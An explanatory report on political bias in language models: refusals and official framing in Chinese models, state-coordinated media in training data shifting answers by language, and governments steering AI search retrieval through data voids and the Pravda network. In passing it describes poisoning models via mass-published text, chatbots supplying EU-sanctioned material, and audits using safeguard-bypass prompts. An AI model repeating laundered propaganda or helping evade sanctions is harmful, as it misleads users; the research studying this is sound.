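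On 28 September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 questions on topics that are sensitive in China. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the results, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers 17 to 41 per cent of the time, and otherwise repeated the official position, deflected or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70 per cent of the time, and Mistral Small, from France, did so 92 per cent of the time.

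Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and businesses, so it gains when customers distrust Chinese competitors. It has published its method and sample answers, which others can check.

### Answers about other countries

China's rules chiefly concern content about China, but their effects may reach further. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (Central European Institute of Asian Studies, 2026) tested this in April 2026 by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 places, on topics ranging from food and geography to elections and human rights.

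An LLM judge scored how far each answer strayed from the place asked about into unnecessary material about China. Kimi K2.5 replaced the requested information with official Chinese positions in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. Kimi's answer to a question about how Australia views the international order soon turned to China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China".

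The topic of a question affected the answer more than the country it was about. Questions about political opposition or human rights triggered the behaviour whether the country was friendly or hostile to China, while questions about food and education usually got normal answers. Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 showed this behaviour much less often in English.

Taiwan was an exception. Across all 40 topics, 81 per cent of the answers about it contained substantial official messaging. Qwen, otherwise among the mildest models, included it in 97.5 per cent of its answers. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

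Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern too. The Chinese models they tested refused far fewer requests about foreign democracies than about China, but they still refused 24 per cent of them, while the American models refused none. In a subtler case from the Aleph Alpha benchmark, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description of censorship in the United States and ended by defending China's management of the internet.

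CEIAS asked each model each question only once per language. It also sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to companies hosting the models. Those companies may add their own instructions, so the results do not show how much of the behaviour comes from the models themselves.

Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek hid key information about Estonian security and inserted Chinese propaganda, according to Sarah Cook's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*. An audit by the non-profit Policy Genome also found that controls in Chinese models reach well beyond domestic politics. When asked about the safety of Chinese technology, DeepSeek gave reassurances and left out documented cases of hacking and espionage.

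### How the language of the question matters

Researchers disagree about whether asking in Chinese changes how models respond. Pan and Xu found a modest effect on refusals. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. Other tests have shown large differences between languages.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. In the study by Yang and colleagues, models refused slightly less often in Chinese, but official framing rose from 6 per cent in English to 16 per cent in Chinese. Every model, including the two foreign ones, used official framing more often in Chinese. Counting only refusals would have made the models look more open in Chinese.

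Liu and colleagues also found that the Chinese models deflected 23 per cent of requests in Chinese, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. When the researchers counted only open refusals, setting a request in China raised the refusal rate by 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Including deflections made the effect in Chinese larger, but it was still smaller than in English. Requests that involved organising other people raised refusals by about the same amount in both languages.

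CEIAS found the largest differences. On the ten most affected topics, the share of answers with substantial official messaging rose from 24 per cent in English to 59 per cent in Mandarin:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

One possible reason answers differ between languages is that a model guesses the user's location from the language of the question. Ozerov tested this by telling models, in a hidden instruction, that a company in a particular country was using them. Some models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when told the company was in mainland China rather than the United States. This suggests that models adapt to their expected audience, but their training text in each language may also matter.

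### What travels with open weights

Many people encounter Chinese models through products that other companies have built on them. Qwen is the most popular choice. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) reports that Qwen's developers had recorded 40 million downloads by September 2024. In 2026, CBS News put the total at more than 3 billion and named Airbnb and Uber among the companies using Qwen (*Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*).

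Alibaba has published more than 460 open models, and other developers have made over 300,000 versions of them, according to Fortune (2026). Downloads do not show how many users a model has, since one company may download it many times. But Colville and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen was the starting point for 39 per cent of the adapted models created on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the first half of 2025.

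Price and speed often matter more to these companies than political content. The Wire China (2025) reports that Airbnb's chief executive preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap". The restrictions matter much more in an AI search tool or a history course than in a customer service bot, which will seldom need to discuss Tiananmen Square.

A company that downloads a model gets only some of the original service's restrictions:

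| Restriction | Where it operates | Does it travel with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned refusals and official framing | In the weights | Yes, unless later training changes them |
| Keyword filters and blocked answers | On the original provider's servers | No |
| Hidden instructions | In the original service | No, the new provider writes its own |
| Account suspensions and staff monitoring | In the original service | No |
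| Choice of web sources | In the original service's search system | No, the new provider chooses its own |

Downloaded weights are not updated daily, as a keyword filter can be, so they cannot contain a restriction specific to an event that happened after training. But a model can still learn in training to describe protests in official terms, and it may describe a new protest that way even when the search tool retrieves accurate reports.

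Like DeepSeek-R1, whose weights contain the restrictions described earlier, a GLM model kept its political restrictions when a European company supplied it. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) tested models offered by European companies in November 2026, including a GLM model available from the French company Mistral. Of that model's answers, 64 per cent in Chinese and 47 per cent in English were propaganda or refusals.

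Political training may also affect non-political tasks such as coding. CEIAS reports a test by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time. Adding a politically sensitive detail, such as saying the code would be used in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50 per cent.

A company can retrain an open-weight model before using it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions that the original avoided. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen endorsed Chinese government positions less often than the original but still showed its slant at times. A company that tests only for refusals could miss this remaining slant.

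Restrictions may also affect models that use none of the original weights. Jarvis AI reports that Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 repeated the Chinese official line in 17 per cent of its answers to the Aleph Alpha questions. Aleph Alpha attributes this to training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Only about 3,500 of the model's 9.3 million training examples came from those models, and the benchmark does not prove that these examples caused the result.

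A model's country of origin therefore does not fully predict its answers. Mistral's own model, Mistral Medium, is not subject to Chinese rules, yet it denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese. It never did so in French or English, although Mendès France collected only ten answers in those languages. The test does not show whether the denials came from Chinese-language training text, examples written by another model or something else.

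## How does state-controlled media influence models that the state does not regulate?

Chinese-language training text may explain why Mistral Medium, a French model, denied in Chinese that the camps in Xinjiang existed. A government that controls newspapers and websites can shape that text without giving orders to any AI company.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this influence. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries. The China studies examine state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government has scripted or selected, regardless of who publishes it. The commercial models tested came mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, American companies that China does not regulate.

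### State text in an open training collection

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the first study used CulturaX, a public collection of web text in many languages. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages that many developers train on. The Chinese part of CulturaX contains 189 million documents.

The researchers compared these documents with two sets of state-coordinated news. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. A web document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. Of the pairs just above the threshold for a match, one assistant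 judged that 86 per cent involved copying, and the other 95 per cent.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese collection. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the same rate. The rate for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions ranged from about 3 per cent to 24 per cent, and was highest for those that mentioned meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

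The study found 41 times as many documents containing state text as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. However, the researchers identified state text by shared wording and Wikipedia documents by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording too, the ratio fell to about 12.

A developer could not remove most of this text by blocking official websites. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared passages with an official article rather than reprinting it, often because standard official phrases had spread across the Chinese internet.

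### How censorship and mass publication work together

What a model learns in pretraining depends partly on how often each account appears in the text. States change that balance by censoring critical accounts and publishing official ones in large numbers.

Suppose the web holds 400 pages about a Party congress, of which 300 are critical and 100 repeat the official account. The official share is 25 per cent. If censors delete 250 of the critical pages, it rises to 67 per cent. If newspapers then publish another 200 versions of the official account, it reaches 86 per cent. A model trained on the resulting pages will learn from six that repeat the official account for every critical one, even though nobody has persuaded anyone or interfered with the model.

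Real training is more complicated, because developers remove duplicate pages and give some sources more weight than others. But CulturaX already excluded duplicates, and official phrases remained where they appeared in pages that otherwise differed.

Money also affects which news articles are available for training models. State outlets do not face the financial pressures that have weakened independent newspapers, and they often leave their articles free to read and copy. Many independent newspapers charge readers, and some, such as the New York Times, are suing to keep their work out of training data.

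Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same wording, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Institutions other than propaganda ministries can also meet these conditions. In a smaller test on national vaccine schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way.

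### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic may have filtered text from state-controlled media out of their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in five of their models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Language models memorise some of the text that appears often in their training data and can complete it when given the beginning.

The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated news and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and counted it as memorised if the model's continuation nearly matched the real ending. The models memorised between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases, several of which were website disclaimers.

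In one case, the opening was an instruction to take Xi Jinping's thought as a guide, and the model completed it word for word with slogans about loyalty to the Party and its leader, including the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences".

Such language is formulaic, so a model might guess the ending without having seen the phrase. To check this, the researchers counted the different endings each opening had in a large sample of web text. Of the ordinary openings, 44 per cent had only one ending, compared with about 6 per cent of the state openings. Memorisation is therefore the better explanation, because the state phrases were harder to guess.

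The test shows that the companies' training data very probably included state-coordinated text. It does not show that the text changed any opinion expressed in the models' answers, since a model can reproduce a slogan without producing answers that support it.

### "Is China an autocracy?"

The third study tested cause and effect by changing the training data. The researchers used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They gave separate copies extra pretraining on three kinds of Chinese text:

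- news that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled papers, similar in topic, year and length but without a script
- general web pages from CulturaX, after removing those that overlapped with state-coordinated news.

Every copy then received the same post-training, mostly in English. Here are four answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese. The three retrained copies were each trained on 64,000 examples.

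| Extra training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Yes, a unitary state under a government that the Communist Party leads |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, a unitary socialist state with a "hybrid" political system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy" |

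The copy trained on general web pages still answered yes, so more training in Chinese alone was not enough to reverse the answer. Training on either kind of news reversed it. Only the copy trained on scripted news also called China a democracy, and it used the Party's vocabulary to do so.

The result was less clear for another question in the same experiment, whether Chinese local elections are fair. The copy trained on general web pages answered yes and wrongly described a multi-party system. The copy trained on unscripted news gave the most critical of the four answers, which included the fact that candidates need government approval.

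The argument therefore depends on the full set of 144 questions about China. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the retrained copy or the original gave the answer more favourable to China. A score of 50 per cent would mean no change. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained copy gave the more favourable answer in almost 80 per cent of the comparisons. The other two kinds of text also raised the score, but by less. These percentages don't measure how much more favourable the answers were.

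The experiment differs from commercial training in ways that probably enlarge the effect. Text that a model sees last tends to influence it most, and here the news came at the end of pretraining. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could offset the news. When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect shrank but did not disappear. They got similar results with a later model, Llama 3.1.

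### Why the language of the question matters

A multilingual model uses one set of weights for all its languages, but the language of a question affects which learned patterns shape the answer. The tokens in a Chinese question appeared mostly in Chinese documents during training, so they make patterns from those documents more likely to influence the answer.

The Llama experiment supports this account. Training on scripted news changed answers most when the questions were in simplified Chinese, the writing system used in mainland China. The next largest effects were in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean. These languages rank in the same order by the number of tokens they share with simplified Chinese. Answers in English changed too, but less.

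This let the researchers test commercial models whose training data they could not see or alter. If state-coordinated text had influenced a model, its answers about Chinese politics should favour the government more in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favourable to China, without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they did so 52.8 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce.

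The researchers repeated the test with LLM judges and more models. The judges rated the Chinese-language answer as kinder to China in 69 per cent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 73 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. The gap was wider for each company's larger model. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern, but several models were also kinder to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Chinese state media often defends those governments, so this result is consistent with state media influencing the models.

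### Questions from real users

The questions researchers write, such as whether a leader is a dictator, may differ from the ones people ask. The fifth study therefore took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. It added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

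The researchers also examined a sample of 98 conversations in which people raised Chinese politics with ChatGPT. In 46 of them, the user asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and in 29 the user asked for information or an opinion. A slant in the model could therefore reach people who never used it, through essays and reports that carry the user's name.

### Thirty-seven countries

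If media control shapes models, the effect should also appear outside China. The sixth study chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its national language, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Norway. No Spanish-speaking country would qualify, because text in Spanish comes from many countries with different media laws.

For each country, the researchers asked four models about 134 questions on its leaders, institutions and political system, once in English and once in the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In countries with the freest media, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the GPT models tended to be slightly more critical in the national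 language.

To test whether some languages produce more favourable answers about everything, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, though models were somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The main result also held with five other measures of media freedom and with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. With Chinese, it held for three of the four models.

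### Could something else explain the results?

People may write more favourably about their own country than foreigners do, whether or not the state censors them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites Johns Hopkins University research on border disputes, in which answers favoured India when the questions were in Hindi and China when they were in Chinese.

Part of the Llama result supports this objection. General Chinese web pages made the model more favourable to China even after the researchers had removed pages that overlapped with state-coordinated news. Scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar topics, so the scripting itself had some effect. But nobody can say how much of the remaining effect is ordinary national sentiment, because many of the general pages were also written under censorship.

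The comparison of countries is a better reply, because if affection for one's own country were the whole explanation, models would also describe Norway more favorably in Norwegian, and they do not. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have different political cultures, and a correlation across 37 countries cannot fully separate the influence of press freedom from the influence of these other differences.

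Post-training could also produce a gap between languages. If a company trains its model mainly in English to give balanced political answers, the model may be less balanced in Chinese. The smaller effect in Llama after post-training in Chinese is consistent with this. The slant could still come from state media in that case, but the company's choice of post-training languages would determine how much of it users see.

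Using models as judges is a smaller problem. Human raters found the same gap in GPT-3.5. When the researchers used a sample of human ratings to correct for the LLM judges' errors, the estimates barely changed. The results were also similar when GPT-4o replaced Claude 3 Opus as the judge of the Claude answers.

The effect of state-coordinated text on commercial models is the most uncertain, because nobody outside the companies can retrain GPT-4o without that text and compare the two versions. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six. That is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the influence, but it leaves the size of the influence in any commercial model unknown.

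The researchers describe the influence so far as "indirect and unintentional". China's scripts were meant for newspaper readers, and many predate ChatGPT. In *Good Authority's State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for a political science website, the researchers write that they have no evidence of past deliberate attempts but expect governments to try.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

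The companies had retired most of the original models by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, so the researchers repeated several of the studies on newer models and published the results on a website.

Its *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six models from different companies judged the answers, which makes it less likely that one judge's preferences produced the result.

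The new test also leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions, so their results cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a bias that is present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer in Chinese won only 59 per cent of the comparisons, but this does not show that the model is neutral, because its English answers are already strongly favourable to China and describe the country's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy".

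*Cross-Model Audit* compares different models in the same language using a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank chess players. Each competitor *i* gets a strength *s*ᵢ, and the probability that it beats competitor *j* is *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on favourability to China is about 40 times the average, so judges would choose its answer as more favourable than an average competitor's about 98 per cent of the time.

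Newer models also complete more of the memorised phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*. This is not surprising, because larger models generally memorise more. But the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment, which may account for some of the increase.

*Cross-National Audit* finds the link between low press freedom and favourable answers again in newer models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 per cent, so comparisons between the two need care.

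### What other researchers found

Two other studies from 2026 compare answers in Chinese and English. Neither examined training data, so their findings can confirm or complicate the pattern but can't show what causes it.

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) studied writing tasks instead of direct questions. They chose 60 political issues from American and Chinese news and asked four models to write texts about them, such as a letter to the user's boss or an outline for a report. Each model received 36,000 requests, half in each language. An LLM judge that had agreed well with human raters classified each text by its stance. The table shows the share of texts that were entirely positive about the issue.

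| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

All four models wrote more positively about China in Chinese, as the Nature paper would predict. They also wrote more positively about American issues in Chinese, which suggests that part of the shift is not specific to China. The increase for Chinese issues was about twice the increase for American issues in the two American models, and about four times in the two Chinese models.

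The comparison is imperfect because some of the "US issues", such as the role of giant pandas in diplomacy, came from Chinese news and concern China just as much.

Chinese state media also criticises the United States, but the American models' overall share of negative texts about US issues fell slightly in Chinese. The share for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 rose from about 19 to 30 per cent.

Lim and Röttger also compared the effects of language and a model's country of origin. Their measure of difference is zero when two sets of answers have the same mix of stances. Switching language produced an average difference of 0.066, and switching between American and Chinese models produced 0.056. Language mattered most for subjects such as Xi Jinping's style of government, while origin mattered more for most American issues. A user who avoids Chinese models but asks in Chinese may therefore get noticeably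 different answers than someone who asks in English.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found a different pattern on one narrow subject, Taiwan's status. Its author, Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions to 17 models. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and avoided Beijing's official phrases. Several Western models did worse in Chinese, which is consistent with an influence from Chinese-language text. But DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English, and two other Chinese models also did slightly worse in English.

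Ko suggests that Chinese developers deliberately aim official messages at foreigners, but the evidence is thin. For the other two models, the gap was only one question out of ten. The Chinese questions were also in traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan, which may have led the models to draw on Taiwanese text or assume the user was Taiwanese.

The study's headline figure is that 15 of the 17 models differed by language, but its results show that four models had the same outcome in both languages on every question, so at most 13 could have differed. A pass also requires the model to accept Taiwan's sovereignty, so the score measures agreement with one side of the dispute rather than neutrality.

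### When a state message loses its source

Readers of the *People's Daily* can see that it is the Party's newspaper and judge its claims accordingly. That information can be lost before a chatbot repeats the same claims. For example, a government office writes a script, and a commercial newspaper prints it as ordinary news. Other websites copy passages from the article, a crawler collects the pages, and a model learns the wording in training. A user of an American company's chatbot then gets an answer with no sign that part of it came from a government office.

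Waight and colleagues call this laundering and worry that it makes state messages more persuasive. They base this concern on other research, which has found that language models can change people's political views. Their own six studies measured only what models write, so they did not test whether readers trust an official claim more when a chatbot makes it than when a state newspaper does.

The links in an AI search tool restore some of the missing information. But if the model's wording or what it presents as normal comes from training, no link can show the origin.

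A company could also make the influence harder to detect without removing it, for example by translating every question into English before its system answers and then translating the reply back. This would eliminate the difference between Chinese and English answers that revealed the influence, but the state-coordinated text would still be in the training data.

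## How can governments influence the sources an AI search tool retrieves?

State-produced text can also enter an answer after training, when an AI search tool fetches pages from the web. A government can influence this step without access to the model, by getting its own pages found or keeping other pages from being found. A page it publishes may affect an answer the same day.

### From the question to the cited answer

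A real question helps to show the steps. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that tracks disinformation, asked two models whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Russia had not, but its Defence Ministry had announced that it had, and the state outlets TASS and Sputnik had carried the announcement. A tool that searches the web goes through roughly five steps to answer such a question:

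1. The tool rewrites the question as search queries. The user's wording often carries over, so a state can promote terms that mainly its own pages use. "Volnoye", for example, is the Russian form of a name that is "Vilne" in Ukrainian, and a search for one may miss reports that use the other.
2. A search engine looks up the queries in its index. The engine differs between tools. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, reports that Claude uses Brave's search, Gemini uses Google's index, and ChatGPT has used a mix of Bing and Google. A state can order an engine to delist pages, make a domestic engine leave them out, or block websites so that crawlers inside the country cannot reach them.
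3. The engine ranks the pages it finds, partly by how well they match the query and partly by signs of authority such as links from other sites. A state can publish the same claim on many sites and in many languages, and can arrange links between them.
4. The tool selects passages from a few of the pages. An article behind a paywall may offer it only a headline, while state outlets usually offer the full text.
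5. The model writes the answer and adds links. A foreign state has no direct control here, and the model can doubt a state source, name it without comment or repeat its claim as fact.

Some states build sites with these steps in mind. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes an audit by the British think tank Demos of web pages belonging to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Demos found that 98 per cent of the pages let AI crawlers copy unlimited text. Miller also counts more than 50 marketing companies that sell similar techniques to brands as "generative engine optimisation". He does not accuse them of working for governments but expects governments to copy their methods.

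### Removing pages from search

Baidu, China's largest search engine, censors its results. An AI search tool that used a censored index like Baidu's would retrieve only permitted pages when asked about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989. Regulation can push companies towards using such an index, as it did when Apple had to work with Baidu's search engine to launch its AI features in China.

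The size of the effect is hard to measure. Outsiders can see the links a Chinese tool returns but not the pages its index left out, and restrictions the model learned in training can cause the same omissions in its answers. A good test would give the same model pages from Baidu and then pages from an uncensored index, and compare the answers. The main audits of 2025 and 2026 instead looked mostly at Russian sources and at tools from Western companies.

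Democratic governments also restrict sources. The European Union began sanctioning Russian outlets in March 2022, starting with RT and Sputnik, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). AI search tools have weakened these bans. In June and August 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for material from sanctioned outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that these three chatbots supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts, and didn't always mention the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. The testers asked for the banned material outright, so the results don't show how often it appears in answers to ordinary questions.

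### Data voids and free state media

A data void is a question or search term for which few reliable pages exist. The false claim about Volnoye created one, because newspapers rarely report that a village has not changed hands. The claim therefore had little competition in the search results. An analysis in Lawfare describes how a story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it.

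Reliable pages may also be closed to AI search tools. Many newspapers charge readers, and they also block AI crawlers because AI companies do not pay them. FDD cites research by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71 per cent of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching pages to answer questions. By contrast, Al Jazeera, funded mainly by the government of Qatar, offers more than a million free articles and does not block the main search crawlers.

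In October and November 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions in English about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, ending each with "Cite your sources". State-aligned media appeared in 57 per cent of the answers. That figure depends heavily on FDD counting Al Jazeera as state-aligned. Al Jazeera appeared for 52 per cent of the questions, and its independence is disputed. Russia's TASS or the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, appeared 20 per cent of the time for neutral questions about Ukraine.

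When asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search for the same question. Free access is a plausible reason why state media appear so often, but FDD did not test this explanation, which it could have done by comparing free and paywalled articles on the same event.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

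The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. It is unrelated to the older Pravda.ru. The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them (one of its English sites had about 955 visitors a month), so the non-profit suspected that the network was meant for AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Some evidence suggests that people close to the Russian state want to influence AI models in this way. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked documents that discuss shaping what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine.

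NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data, made the network widely known with *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, replied that the effect was small and came mostly from data voids. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), then examined links to Russian state sources of every kind.

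| | NewsGuard | *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | 13 prompts, 10 of them on narrow claims | 15 questions on five topics about the war |
| Languages | Published examples are in English | English | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish |
| Tools | Ten, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok |
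| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% | Not measured |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% | Two links in all |
| Linked to any Russian state source | Not reported | Not measured | 18% |

The gap between 34 and 5 per cent comes partly from how each team asked its questions and scored the answers. NewsGuard asked about every claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and then in a way meant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around safeguards. Its published rate combines all three. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a general caution, while the research note counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

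The note's evidence for data voids is that all 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow prompts, such as those about obscure stories of biological laboratories in Armenia. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda links. Almost all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers argue that if the network had broadly corrupted the models, its links should have appeared for many kinds of questions.

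That is good evidence that the network had not flooded search results on well-covered topics. But 13 prompts is a small sample, and a data void does not rule out manipulation, since a state can deliberately invent a story that nobody else will have written about. The researchers accept that some voids may be artificial. Links also show only what a tool retrieved, so a claim that a model learned in pretraining, the route that Waight and colleagues studied, could appear without a link.

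The ISD study supports the sceptics about the Pravda network but not about Russian state sources in general. Openly state-run outlets such as RT and Sputnik, and sites tied to Russian intelligence, appeared far more often than the network. The tools also linked to Russian state sources more often when questions were slanted, in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased ones, and 24 per cent when the user demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Someone who already holds that view will therefore tend to receive more state sources.

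Results were similar across the five languages in the ISD study, which did not include Russian or Chinese. In a separate NewsGuard audit that the Social Science Research Council describes, ten chatbots failed on 55 per cent of questions in Russian and 51 per cent in Chinese, compared with 43 per cent in English and 34 per cent in French. Answers that neither repeated nor corrected the false claim also counted as failures. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the weaker and more state-controlled sources available in Russian and Chinese.

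### Audits from 2026

The largest audit so far, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 questions generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers to the propaganda-based questions matched Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

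*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), an earlier version of the study, criticises previous audits for using few questions, hiding how they chose them and ignoring the randomness of models' answers. A single ranking of tools can also mislead, because different tools did well on different measures. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude was best at correcting Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

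GDI found much higher rates in October 2026 because it looked for the worst case, building its questions from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about false or contested claims, and both repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of them. But Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in only 20 per cent. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral in about a third.

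Both sets of figures can be right. Propaganda seldom appears in the answer when someone asks why Russia invaded Ukraine, but it quite often does when someone checks a new rumour about a small village. Neither audit measured how often people ask each kind of question, so overall exposure to propaganda is unknown.

The Demos audit from July 2026 falls between the two. The researchers took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products, and collected 3,000 answers from five models in English, French and German. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52 per cent of the answers rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Another 16.6 per cent endorsed it, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. The remaining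 30.9 per cent discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

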